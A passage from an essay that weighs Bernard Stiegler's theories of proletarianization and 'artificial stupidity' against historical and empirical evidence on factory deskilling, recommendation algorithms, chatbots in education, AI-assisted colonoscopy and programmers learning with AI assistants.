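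Van Daal also argues that the word "proletarian" obscures who was harmed by these failures. Subprime borrowers who defaulted lost their homes, while many financiers stayed rich despite having understood no more than the borrowers. Stiegler answered a similar point by saying that a good salary did not make Greenspan any less proletarianized. That is consistent with his definition, but it does not address the harm to the borrowers.

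### Taking the skill back in

Stiegler wrote that "there is no exteriorization without interiorization", except in proletarianization. A medical student learns surgery partly from books in which earlier surgeons recorded what they knew, and she may later add to those books herself. Proletarianization breaks this circuit, because the worker's knowledge goes into the machine and nobody needs the worker to learn it again.

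**Handing over a skill is therefore harmful when people cannot reabsorb it as new knowledge**, a criterion that can be applied to other techniques. The new knowledge does not have to be the old skill. By this criterion, a weaver who can no longer set up a drawloom but has learned to design for punched cards has not been harmed.

As with any pharmakon, the outcome depends on how people use the machine. Stiegler applied this to schools in the 2016 interview. He did not want pupils to use computers before they were fifteen or sixteen, and he wanted them to understand what a computer is, which he considered completely different from using one. He also called knowledge a kind of care, since someone who knows how a thing works can look after it.

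If a loom starts weaving a petal with a gap in it, a tender who has only ever watched the loom can stop it and call someone, but a tender who understands the punched cards can find and replace the faulty one. That tender might also go on to alter the pattern.

Whether a machine adds to or reduces knowledge also depends on whose knowledge is considered. Lyon needed designers and card-cutters after the Jacquard loom arrived, so the city as a whole may have gained knowledge, but a drawboy who lost his job did not necessarily become a designer. Researchers would therefore have to follow the people whose work the machine took over, not just count skilled jobs before and after it arrived.

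If most of those people came to understand the new process well enough to correct and change it, without anyone organising their training, Stiegler would be wrong that machines destroy knowledge by default. As with writing, the test needs a separate measure of knowledge, such as how long the work takes to learn or which faults a worker can fix. Researchers have begun to take similar measurements of people who work with AI.

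### Did factories deskill their workers?

Labour historians have argued about this since 1974, when Harry Braverman, who had trained as a coppersmith, published *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. Braverman argued that managers separate planning work from doing it. Following the engineer Frederick Taylor, they study what a skilled worker does, write it down, and give it to cheaper workers as instructions. This is very close to grammatization, although the managers use a stopwatch instead of punched cards.

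Other scholars found that new skills developed alongside the machines. The economist James Bessen studied the cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, where young women from farms operated power looms. The women needed months of practice to reach full speed, and they gradually learned to run more looms at once. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that in the early twentieth century, American industries that used more capital and electricity tended to employ better-educated production workers.

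Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different workers. Braverman started from the craftsman, who had a trade to lose, while the women at Lowell had never been handloom weavers. Overall, the evidence counts against a general law that machines strip producers of knowledge. It fits the narrower claim that people with the old skill often lose it, or can no longer make a living from it, while other people learn the new one.

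How employers set up the machines also makes a difference. In the 1940s, engineers at General Electric built a machine tool that recorded a machinist's movements on tape and played them back. Industry mostly adopted a rival system, numerical control, in which programmers in an office wrote the instructions from drawings. The historian David Noble argued that managers preferred it partly because it took control away from the shop floor. Numerical control could also cut complicated aircraft parts that a machinist could hardly have made by hand for the tape to record.

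But numerical control did not have to leave the machinist ignorant. In the early 1980s Arndt Sorge and colleagues compared firms in Britain and West Germany that used computer-controlled machine tools. The British firms more often kept programming in a separate office. The German firms, which could draw on many workers who had served apprenticeships, more often let the operators do some of the programming.

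## Search engines, recommendation algorithms and "artificial stupidity"

The AI that Stiegler wrote about in his last decade ran search engines, recommendation lists, online advertising and financial trading. He thought these systems were doing to scientists, judges and other experts what the loom had done to the drawboy. His favourite evidence, apart from Greenspan's testimony, was a magazine article.

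### "Correlation is enough"

In *The End of Theory*, Chris Anderson (2008), the editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, argued that large amounts of data were making the scientific method obsolete. Two things can vary together by coincidence, so scientists had always built a model of how something works and then tested it. Anderson claimed that with enough data they could skip the model: "Correlation is enough." Google, for example, ranked web pages by counting the links to them and did not need to know why one page was better than another.

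His best scientific example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced the DNA in samples of seawater and air. Venter discovered thousands of species without seeing any of them. When a stretch of DNA matched nothing in the database, he counted it as a new species.

But Venter needed a theory to do that. An unfamiliar sequence is evidence of a new species only if organisms inherit their DNA with small changes, so that close relatives have similar sequences. Google also relied on a theory, that people tend to link to pages they find useful. Anderson also quoted Google's research director, Peter Norvig, as saying that people could increasingly succeed without models, but Norvig later denied saying this.

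Google soon provided a counterexample with Flu Trends, which it launched in November 2008 to estimate levels of flu from what people searched for. In the winter of 2012–13, Flu Trends estimated about twice as many visits to the doctor for flu-like illness as the US health authorities did. The engineers had a correlation but no model of why people search for flu symptoms. With such a model, they might have foreseen that the correlation would break down.

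Stiegler treated Anderson's article as a symptom and never thought it was right about science. *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016) is a transcript of the October 2014 seminar at the Centre Pompidou where he explained why. In his view, Anderson had abolished the difference between fact and law. A judge knows that the world is unjust and treats the law as a promise about how people want it to be. Someone content with correlations knows what tends to happen but has no reason to ask what ought to happen or what the facts mean.

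Stiegler also co-authored a more cautious account, *Anthropocene, exosomatization and negentropy*, with Montévil and colleagues. They accept that critics had answered Anderson, and blame the decline of theory in the sciences mostly on how institutions are run and on the growing influence of marketing in publishing and funding. If they are right, scientists could lose the habit of theorising even if no computer took it over.

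### Government by profile

To explain how these systems affect ordinary people, Stiegler drew on the Belgian philosophers Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns. They used *governmentality*, Foucault's word for the ways authorities steer people's conduct. In *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (2013), they defined *algorithmic governmentality* as steering that uses the automated collection and analysis of data to anticipate what people may do and to act on it beforehand.

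They divided the process into three stages. First, companies and governments store whatever traces people leave, without deciding what the traces are for. A single trace, such as a late-night post on a support forum, means little, so people give it up readily. Next, software searches the store for correlations without starting from a hypothesis. Finally, someone applies the resulting profile to a particular person. At the seminar, Rouvroy imagined life insurers that use forum posts to identify victims of domestic violence and charge them higher premiums. Each customer would then pay for her own risk. Most people would think that society should share this risk, even though the price might be accurate.

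Rouvroy and Berns contrast this with older statistics, which compared people with an average. A profile can include everything unusual about a person, so it looks fairer than a crude category, but the person rarely learns what it contains and so can't dispute it. Rouvroy also compared profiling with law. People can break a law and then argue in court that it is wrong. If a system changes their surroundings so that they never get the chance to act, there is nothing to argue about. Operators screening for fraud or terrorism also don't treat false alarms as failures, because they want to miss nobody.

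This describes a real tendency but exaggerates how far it has gone, because people do challenge such systems in court. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal records to flag people who might commit benefit fraud. The judges found that it violated the right to private life.

Stiegler disagreed with Rouvroy about the limits of these systems. She thought some things cannot be digitised, including the abandoned projects of the past, what a person has not yet done, and pity. He replied that everything can be digitised, but not everything can be reduced to a calculation. He had worked with the French National Library on software to help readers interpret texts, and he rejected any ban on big data.

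### The score and the judge

To explain what calculation leaves out, Stiegler borrowed a distinction from Kant. In his simplified version, the *understanding* analyses experience by classifying things and finding regularities, while *reason* brings the results together and decides what to do about them. In *Automatic Society* (2015; English translation 2016), he argued that algorithms automate the understanding and run it so fast that they bypass reason.

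A judge deciding whether to release a prisoner may receive a computer-generated risk score, which shows how often people with similar records have committed another crime. The score doesn't show how large that risk must be to justify keeping a man in prison for something he may never do, so the judge still has to decide that herself. But as Rouvroy observed, a judge who goes against the recommendation takes personal responsibility for any later offence. This gives her a strong incentive to follow it, even though the decision is still hers.

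Stiegler also emphasized speed and calculated that digital signals travel about four million times faster than nerve impulses. This comparison is not very informative, because nerve speed is not what limits judgement. A parole decision takes weeks because people have to gather evidence and argue about it. Speed matters when an action is over before anyone can argue about it, as in automated trading.

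Stiegler's answer was *disautomatization*, which means interrupting an automatic process to judge, interpret or invent. He thought records always leave several interpretations open, and that someone has to choose between them. He still wanted automation, and hoped computers would do more of the analysis so that people had more time to discuss the results.

Gerald Moore recounts in *Crediting Stiegler* that Stiegler's final essay discussed a May 2020 paper in *The Lancet* on the dangers of treating Covid-19 with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine. The paper seemed to draw on the records of 96,000 patients, and the World Health Organization paused part of a trial because of it. Outside researchers then noticed figures that could not be right. The company that owned the database would not open it to auditors, and the journal retracted the paper within two weeks. The researchers who asked where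 the numbers came from were disautomatizing in Stiegler's sense. Their questions did not show that the drugs worked, and large trials soon found that hydroxychloroquine did not help patients in hospital.

Engineers have to choose what a recommendation system should maximise, such as the number of minutes people spend watching, so automated systems may not do away with decisions as Stiegler suggested. This choice is a decision about ends, which is what he meant by reason. A few employees make it in advance for everyone else, so the better complaint is about who decides, which Stiegler had already made about television.

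### The Shanghai lecture

In a lecture in Shanghai on 23 November 2018, Stiegler (2018) explained how artificial intelligence can become artificial stupidity. He began by defining intelligence broadly as whatever directs behaviour towards a goal, whether or not the creature has the goal in mind. A squirrel that finds its buried acorns is intelligent in this sense. *Noetic* intelligence, from the Greek word for mind, is the reflective kind, the ability to think about a thing as the thing it is.

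He then claimed that all noetic, or reflective, intelligence is artificial. He dated it to about forty thousand years ago, long after the first tools, and associated it with works of art. From then on, people could think with what others had left behind, first paintings and later writing, telescopes, calculating machines and recordings. Each changed what people could perceive, imagine and work out. AI continues this process, so Stiegler rejected the usual contrast between natural human minds and artificial machines.

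Stiegler then said that natural intelligence can fail, which eventually means death, but can't be stupid. Army ants that lose the main trail, for example, sometimes follow one another's scent in a circle until they die. In Stiegler's terms, they have failed but have not been stupid, because they had no knowledge to give up. People keep much of their intelligence in things outside their bodies, and each of these things is a pharmakon that can also harm them. They may have the knowledge that would save them in a library and never relearn it.

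In *Automatic Society*, a talk named after Stiegler's book, Crogan explains that Stiegler followed the philosopher Gilles Deleuze in treating stupidity as a way of thinking, in which people fall back on the opinions of their group, rather than as making mistakes. Crogan says his students are stupid in this sense when they come to class without having done the reading and repeat what they have picked up from the media, and so is he when he teaches a subject without rethinking what he already believes about it.

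By this definition, animals can't be stupid, except perhaps those that learn from one another. Stiegler's argument requires only that people can lose knowledge through the devices that store it, so it doesn't depend on a sharp line between humans and animals.

Stiegler concluded that artificial stupidity is "what persists in accelerating entropy instead of deferring it", and that it does this by destroying knowledge. He thought that only knowledge allows a society to change course for the better, which he called a positive *bifurcation*. Algorithms could help bring about such a change, but people would have to redesign them to support deliberation.

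Stiegler saw a forerunner in Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener had warned of a "fascist ant-state". (Stiegler dated the warning to 1948, but his footnote cites *The Human Use of Human Beings*, published in 1950.) Wiener argued that an ant's body fixes what it can do, whereas humans can go on learning, so a society that gives everyone a permanent function wastes what is best in them. Stiegler added a mechanism, which he called *digital pheromones*. An ant that finds food leaves a scent, and the ants that follow it make the scent stronger. Similarly, people leave clicks and purchases, which platforms use to guide the next user, who leaves more of the same.

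### One phrase, several meanings

In the same lecture, Stiegler used "artificial stupidity" for several other things. One was *functional stupidity*, which the management scholars Mats Alvesson and André Spicer described in 2012. In organisations that have it, capable employees don't ask for reasons or question the goals they are given. This keeps work running smoothly, and can be comfortable for everybody until something goes wrong. Another was *social cooling*, Tijmen Schep's term for people censoring themselves because they know others may use their data against them. Stiegler also included mental overload that destroys attention, Adam Smith's torpor, and software that lures and deceives people.

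Stiegler even saw a use for artificial stupidity. Software from IRCAM, the music centre he once directed, could produce the Queen of the Night's aria from *The Magic Flute* with every note right, but the result was unbearable until someone added faults. Programmers similarly make chess programs blunder so that beginners can enjoy playing them.

Mróz quotes Stiegler alongside the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who worried that computers were too stupid and had already taken over the world. Domingos was concerned about machines that are bad at their jobs, which none of the meanings above refers to.

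Stiegler's conclusion relies on "stupidity" meaning the destruction of knowledge. Overload, torpor and self-censorship matter to his argument because they stop people from using or sharing what they know. Functional stupidity fits this meaning less well, since the employees Alvesson and Spicer describe can still reflect but have learned not to. In *For a Neganthropology*, Stiegler had said that what he calls *systemic* stupidity goes well beyond functional stupidity, because digital networks bypass people's knowledge altogether. He dropped this distinction in Shanghai, although it affects the remedy. A firm can encourage employees to ask questions again by rewarding them for it, but people who have lost the relevant knowledge need someone to teach them.

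### Four ways to ask a question

Stiegler's definition also depends on the word "entropy", which is harder to defend. Suppose people search for information about a new medicine using four phrasings, each accounting for 25% of searches. The search engine then starts to suggest the most popular phrasing first. One gets slightly ahead by chance, more people accept the suggestion, and its share rises to 70% while the others fall to 10% each.

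Popular items can become more popular in this way. In 2006 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 14,000 people listened to unknown songs and could download them. When participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, the hits became bigger. Different songs also became hits in different groups, though all the groups started with the same list.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, used *entropy* for the average uncertainty about which item will come next. The formula is:

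H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each phrasing. With four equal shares, H is 4 × 0.25 × 2, or 2 bits, so it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which phrasing somebody used. After the change, H is 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.322, or about 1.36 bits. The searches have become less diverse and their entropy has fallen, yet Stiegler called this kind of loss *entropic*, as if entropy had risen.

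Stiegler drew on physics, and thought that cultural differences disappear in much the same way as differences in temperature. *Entropies and the Anthropocene crisis* (Montévil, 2021) gives the example of pouring warm and cold water into the same pot. As the temperatures even out, entropy rises and an engine can no longer use the difference to do work.

Shannon's measure fits Stiegler's view if places are added to the example. Suppose there are four towns of equal size, each with its own phrasing that everyone there uses. Entropy within each town is zero, because everyone knows what the next person will type. The search engine then spreads the same 70–10–10–10 mixture to every town. Entropy across the whole population falls from 2 bits to 1.36, as before, but within each town it rises from zero to 1.36. The phrasing of a search no longer indicates which town it came from.

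Stiegler wrote that negentropy is always relative to an observer and a place, and that something entropic from one angle can be negentropic from another. He did no such calculation himself, but the four towns support his claim. Anyone who calls a search engine entropic therefore has to specify the angle, which Stiegler usually didn't do.

### Would paving the Amazon help?

*Negentropy* does not solve the problem. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger suggested that living things stay alive by keeping their entropy low, and Léon Brillouin later shortened "negative entropy" to "negentropy". Negentropy is entropy with a minus sign, so it rises by about 0.64 bits in the original example as three of the phrasings become less common. Stiegler wanted an economy that defines value as an increase in negentropy, which, taken literally, would reward the search engine for making everyone type the same thing.

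The astrophysicist Aurélien Barrau raised a similar objection after one of Stiegler's lectures, saying that one of the best ways to fight entropy would be to cover the Amazon in concrete. Montévil (2021), in *Sciences et entropocène*, reports this and adds that freezing the whole Earth would work too. He replies that Stiegler wanted to protect the organisation of living things and societies, and never wanted to minimise the entropy produced on Earth.

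For this Stiegler turned to *anti-entropy*, a concept that Francis Bailly and Giuseppe Longo introduced into theoretical biology. According to *Randomness and Multi-level Interactions in Biology* (2011), negentropy cancels out an equal amount of entropy, but anti-entropy does not. Biologists might want such a concept because a cell has to produce entropy to stay organised. Many of its compounds reach the place where they are needed by diffusion, which increases entropy. For the same reason, *Biological Organization and Negative Entropy* (2008) argues that an increase in biological organisation is not a decrease in physical entropy.

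Montévil's example of lost anti-entropy is the timing of plants and their pollinators, which evolved to be active at the same time of year. Some species respond to air temperature and others to day length, so their seasons drift apart as the climate warms. Some plants go unpollinated and some insects go hungry. The organisation has become more random, which is what Stiegler meant by entropy in a society.

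This is an improvement because it shifts attention from how evenly people use the four phrasings to what each one does. Society loses little when three of them fall out of use if all four mean the same thing, but if one leads people to the medicine's side effects and another to who paid for the trials, losing either matters.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure the anti-entropy of a society, and *Biological Organization and Negative Entropy* describes its own analysis of complexity as largely qualitative for now. So Stiegler can't claim the authority of physics when he says that a platform increases entropy. Even specialists sometimes use these terms in questionable ways. Montévil and colleagues write that a constant string of digits has the maximum information in Shannon's sense, but on the usual reading, a source that always sends the same digit provides none.

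Moore raises a further difficulty, which is that entropy may sometimes be beneficial. The neuroscientist Robin Carhart-Harris has argued that healthy adult brains suppress entropy, and that a temporary increase, for example from a psychedelic drug, may help people who are stuck in rigid patterns of thought. The search engine that now gets one phrasing from 70% of its users would also benefit from more entropy in Shannon's sense. Stiegler's term *noodiversity*, the variety of ways of thinking in a society, better describes what he wanted to protect, and his argument about search engines doesn't require him to call its loss entropy.

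### Too certain about certainty

Moore teaches at Durham University and co-wrote *Bifurcate* (2020), the last collective book that Stiegler directed. He reports that several readers have criticised Stiegler for announcing the collapse of civilisation with a good deal of certainty, even though Stiegler accused computational capitalism of blind certainty because it tries to eliminate whatever it can't calculate.

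The philosopher David-François Sebbah finds an "almost oracular tone" in Stiegler's late work. Early on, Stiegler had argued patiently through Husserl and Heidegger. Sebbah says that in the later books he moved rapidly between diagnoses of the age and a mass of sources, without the close reading or empirical evidence to support his conclusions. Jean-Hugues Barthélémy complains that from about 2010 Stiegler kept coining words that he never developed into proper concepts. He referred readers to equally brief discussions elsewhere, or to future books that never appeared. One of Barthélémy's examples is "neganthropy", Stiegler's extension of negentropy to human affairs, and the trouble with the four phrasings suggests that he is right about this term.

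Moore defends Stiegler by suggesting that his dogmatism was a symptom of the exhaustion he had diagnosed in others. Bateson, whose work on Alcoholics Anonymous Stiegler admired, thought that an alcoholic experiences drinking as part of who he is, so giving it up would mean giving up himself. Moore suggests that exhausted people cling to their beliefs in the same way, because changing their minds would be one demand too many. He also cites Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher of medicine, who wrote that the sick hold on obsessively to the only way of living in which they still feel almost normal.

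This explanation is generous and may well be true, but it does not supply the missing evidence. It could also be used to excuse anyone, including the technology executives whose certainty Stiegler attacked. Moore does not claim that it proves Stiegler right, and he thinks anyone who wants to continue the work will have to give up some of Stiegler's certainties.

One of these is about how algorithms affect people's view of the world. Moore himself writes that social media platforms filter out opposing views and enclose their users in bubbles, but he cites no measurements.

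### Do recommendations narrow what people see?

Researchers have often measured how recommendation algorithms affect the diversity of what people choose, and the answer depends on whether they look at individuals or at everyone together. Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar (2019) analysed an experiment on the website of a large North American retailer, with more than a million users. Some users saw recommendations based on what similar customers had bought or viewed, and others saw none. The recommendations helped customers discover new products, so they did not always reduce the variety of what each customer bought, and could even increase it. But similar customers discovered the same products, so the overall diversity of sales fell.

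This supports Stiegler's argument more than the usual idea of a filter bubble does, because noodiversity is a property of a society rather than of individuals. It can fall even when each person reads more widely than before, if people's reading lists become more alike.

Music seems to be different. In 2020 researchers from Spotify and the University of Toronto found that people listened to a narrower range of music when they relied on recommendations. Listeners who broadened their taste over time did so by choosing more of the music themselves. The researchers also found that listeners with broad tastes were more likely to stay with the service and to pay for it. Stiegler predicted that such systems would destroy themselves by using up the variety they depend on. But a company that notices the link between broad tastes and subscriptions has a commercial reason to change its algorithm.

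The evidence for political bubbles is weaker. Ronald Robertson and colleagues (2023) found that participants chose to read more partisan news than Google Search showed them around the US elections of 2018 and 2020. In an experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced participants' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 election. On Facebook, participants saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the algorithm had been narrowing their feeds somewhat. They also saw more untrustworthy content. Participants' political attitudes did not measurably change.

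All these studies count products, songs or the political leanings of news sources, which are only rough signs of how people think. Two newspapers can support opposite parties and reason in the same way. For Stiegler, noodiversity also included people's ability to master the instruments they think with, and none of the experiments measured that.

He would probably have added that people's choices prove little, because earlier recordings helped to form their preferences. That reply could be used to dismiss any result, but an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, gives it some support. In 2023 Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on several political questions, but those who switched it off did not move back. Part of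 the reason seems to be that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. The list of accounts a person follows is a tertiary retention in Stiegler's sense, and it still affects what she sees after the algorithm that shaped it is turned off. Experiments that turn an algorithm off for a few months may therefore underestimate its influence.

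## Chatbots, learning and professional skill

Chatbots write new text, whereas recommendation algorithms select from what people have already written, sung or filmed. Anne Alombert has extended Stiegler's idea of proletarianization to chatbots and predicts that their users will lose abilities. Researchers have now run enough experiments on students, doctors and programmers to check part of this prediction.

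### "Dare to use AI"

In July 2025 the French government launched a plan to spread AI through the country's companies under the slogan *Osez l'IA*, "Dare to use AI". Alombert (2025), in *Pharmacologie de l’ « intelligence artificielle »*, compared the slogan with Kant's motto for the Enlightenment, *sapere aude*, or "dare to know". Kant wanted people to have the courage to use their own understanding without direction from anyone else. He mocked people who decide they need not think as long as they can pay others to do it for them, and Alombert adapted his remark to people who pay for ChatGPT.

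The comparison is harsh on the government, because its plan included training and a person can both dare to use AI and dare to know. Kant objected to lazy readers, not to books, so chatbots should likewise be judged by how much of the work of understanding their users still do.

Alombert thinks it will usually be very little. Factory workers handed their know-how to machine tools, and people are now handing over the ability to write and speak, which she calls the *proletarianization of expression*. Suppose a woman has to write a letter of condolence. She draws on what she remembers of the dead man and imagines how his widow will read the letter. Her letter comes from her own life, so nobody else would write quite the same one. A language model calculates a probable sequence of words from an enormous stock of other people's text. If the woman sends the model's letter, she has not exercised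 her memory or imagination, and the widow gets something close to the average condolence letter. Alombert expects that if the woman does this every time, she will lose the ability to write one herself.

Alombert called her 2025 book on the subject *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On artificial stupidity"). In *Aux miroirs de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), a conversation with Henri Verdier and Philippe Lemoine, she explains that she meant AI systems may destroy some of people's mental capacities and, above all, flood the world with insipid text and images. She did not mean that the systems themselves are stupid. Asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent, she says, is like asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. For her, stupidity is a collective loss of meaning rather than a defect in anyone's intellect.

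Lemoine asked why, if AI is a pharmakon, she had treated it as a poison from the outset. She replied that she wanted to counter companies that sell chatbots as a cure for loneliness or a shortage of teachers. In her view the algorithms are a pharmakon, but the business model behind today's generative AI is "intrinsically toxic". Her 2025 article describes a better use. The artist Judith Deschamps trained a language model on her conversations with a group of elderly people, some of them ill, and the model now helps them tell their life stories.

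There is decent evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, and some could get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas more highly on average, but those stories resembled one another more. *PAUSE* (2026), which introduces a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI, cites a similar result for novice designers. Those who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used an ordinary image search or no aid. As with the retailer's recommendations, each person may benefit while the group becomes less diverse.

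Alombert also expects people's thinking to converge. She cites studies suggesting that scientists who write with ChatGPT use words typical of it more often, and she follows the linguist Émile Benveniste in holding that the categories of a language condition the categories of thought. She concludes that everyone will end up writing, speaking and thinking like a chatbot. Published papers are poor evidence for this, because a scientist who pastes in a paragraph by ChatGPT changes the paper's vocabulary but not necessarily their own. Speech is better evidence, and Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that speakers on academic YouTube channels used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. But some of the speakers may have been reading from scripts written with ChatGPT, and a person who picks up "delve" does not necessarily think differently.

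### An hour with ChatGPT

Alombert relies on an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for her claim that individuals lose abilities. She writes that the experiment shows "atrophie cérébrale" (cerebral atrophy) in people who use ChatGPT, and that their brains have great difficulty returning to normal activity without it.

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people from Boston-area universities to write essays on college entrance exam questions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. They wrote for twenty minutes in each of three sessions, spread over four months, while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded their brains' electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, meaning how strongly activity in one part of the brain influenced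 activity in another. Connectivity was highest in the group without tools and up to about 55% lower in the ChatGPT group.

After each session the researchers asked participants to quote from the essay they had just written. None of the ChatGPT users could do so correctly after the first session. After the third, only six of the 18 failed, even though they were still using ChatGPT. By then they knew the question was coming, so they had probably failed at first in part because they paid little attention to the text.

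Eighteen participants came back for a fourth session and swapped conditions. The former ChatGPT users wrote unaided, and their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had been writing unaided all along. Kosmyna and colleagues called this *cognitive debt*, because people save mental effort at first but are worse off later.

None of this is atrophy, the wasting away of tissue. EEG does not measure that, and the participants had spent a total of one hour writing with ChatGPT. Alombert's footnote cites a magazine's summary of the experiment, which contains the phrase, rather than the paper. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked people not to describe their results with words such as "brain rot", "harm" or "damage", which the researchers had not used.

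The evidence for cognitive debt is also weak. In a comment on the MIT paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that an experiment of this design would need about 159 participants. They also criticise the MIT team for running up to 1,000 statistical analyses on pairs of electrodes without explaining how it chose them. The MIT paper is inconsistent about which group quoted better in the fourth session. Lower connectivity may also reflect a different strategy or less motivation, rather than less thought. The search-engine users could quote their essays as well as the people without tools, so the harm did not simply increase with the amount of help.

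Another problem with the fourth session is that the people who had always written unaided had already practised doing so three times, while the ChatGPT users had not practised it at all. The ChatGPT users may have missed an hour of practice without losing any ability they had at the start.

### One model, two tutors

A good test of Stiegler's view would give people the same technique in two forms and see whether the harm depends on the form. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test close to this one, with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school.

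In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on problems and then took an exam without aids. During practice, one group had only their books and notes. Another had GPT Base, a plain chat window running GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with instructions that teachers had helped to write. The instructions were to give hints instead of answers, and they included the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes students were likely to make.

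During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the group that had only books and notes, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. But in the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without a chatbot, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as them. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that he had not expected AI to harm learning.

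Bastani and colleagues think the students used the plain chatbot as a crutch, asking it for answers instead of working them out. Like the pupils Thamus warned about, the students did not notice that they had learned less.

Stiegler's account of the pharmakon fits the experiment well. The plain tool harmed the ability it took over, and the harm largely disappeared when teachers and researchers made an organised effort to prevent it. Alombert could also point out that GPT Base resembled the product OpenAI was selling, while others had to design the safer version. But GPT Tutor ran on OpenAI's model too, so schools can use the technology safely without waiting for the industry to reform.

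GPT Tutor was not much of a remedy, though, since its users did far better in practice but then learned no more than students with a textbook. The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in manner. GPT-4 solved only about half of the practice problems correctly, while GPT Tutor was given the solutions. Repeating the experiment with current models, which rarely get school mathematics wrong, could separate the two effects. The result could go either way, because students can learn from a correct explanation but can also copy a correct answer with less thought.

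Other people have learned from explanations that a chatbot wrote. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems. The scores of those who received ChatGPT's explanations improved by 17%, compared with less than 2% for those who received no help. The effect of ChatGPT's explanations did not differ significantly from that of explanations by human tutors.

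The Turkish exams came straight after the practice, so they cannot show whether the loss lasts. *PAUSE* cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could do for them, and they remembered less in later supervised tests. This suggests a lasting loss, but nobody assigned the students to use or avoid ChatGPT, so other changes over the decade may have contributed.

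There is also some evidence against cumulative harm. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer uses of AI. But it compared separate groups of students and did not follow any of them for years.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a survey of students in science and engineering, raises the possibility of a "cognitive debt cycle," in which students who delegate their thinking get worse at it and so have more reason to delegate. The survey also found that neither seniority nor experience with AI made students more responsible users. In Stiegler's morphine example, experience made the difference between adopting a drug and merely adapting to it, but experience alone does not seem to be enough with AI.

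### Looking for polyps with the software off

Students may never have learned to do what a chatbot does for them, so researchers need to study experts to find out whether people lose skills they already have. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Image-recognition software can now mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

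The software often helps doctors find polyps. In one randomized trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of examinations with the software and 40.4% without it.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without software that points out polyps, after they had become used to working with it. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. Perhaps they had come to rely on the software to point out polyps and searched less carefully themselves.

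Other factors could explain the result. The patients in the two periods may have differed, and the doctors were busier in the second. The centres did 795 examinations in the first three months and almost 1,400 in the next three, including those done with the software. Sánchez considers the result a signal that needs further testing, since it rests on one before-and-after comparison.

A newer Norwegian trial did not find a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. (Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.) Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp measuring 5 millimetres or more:

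| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors. Their rate remained somewhat higher after they stopped using it, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the kinds of patients the doctors saw. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the benefit to last, but the doctors seem to have neither lost skill nor learned anything from the software.

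This makes the Polish result less worrying but does not refute it. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27% in Poland. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the 95% confidence interval ranged from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp, so it only just excludes a decline as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would not show whether doctors had stopped noticing them. In the randomized trial, the software's benefit came mainly from adenomas smaller than a centimetre, including many of the tiniest ones.

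### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Programming combines the two situations, because professionals constantly have to learn new tools. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied this for the AI company Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who knew the language Python but had not used Trio, one of its libraries. The programmers had to complete two short tasks with Trio, and half of them could use an AI assistant capable of writing all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

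The programmers who used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The difference was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code does not work. The AI users were not significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

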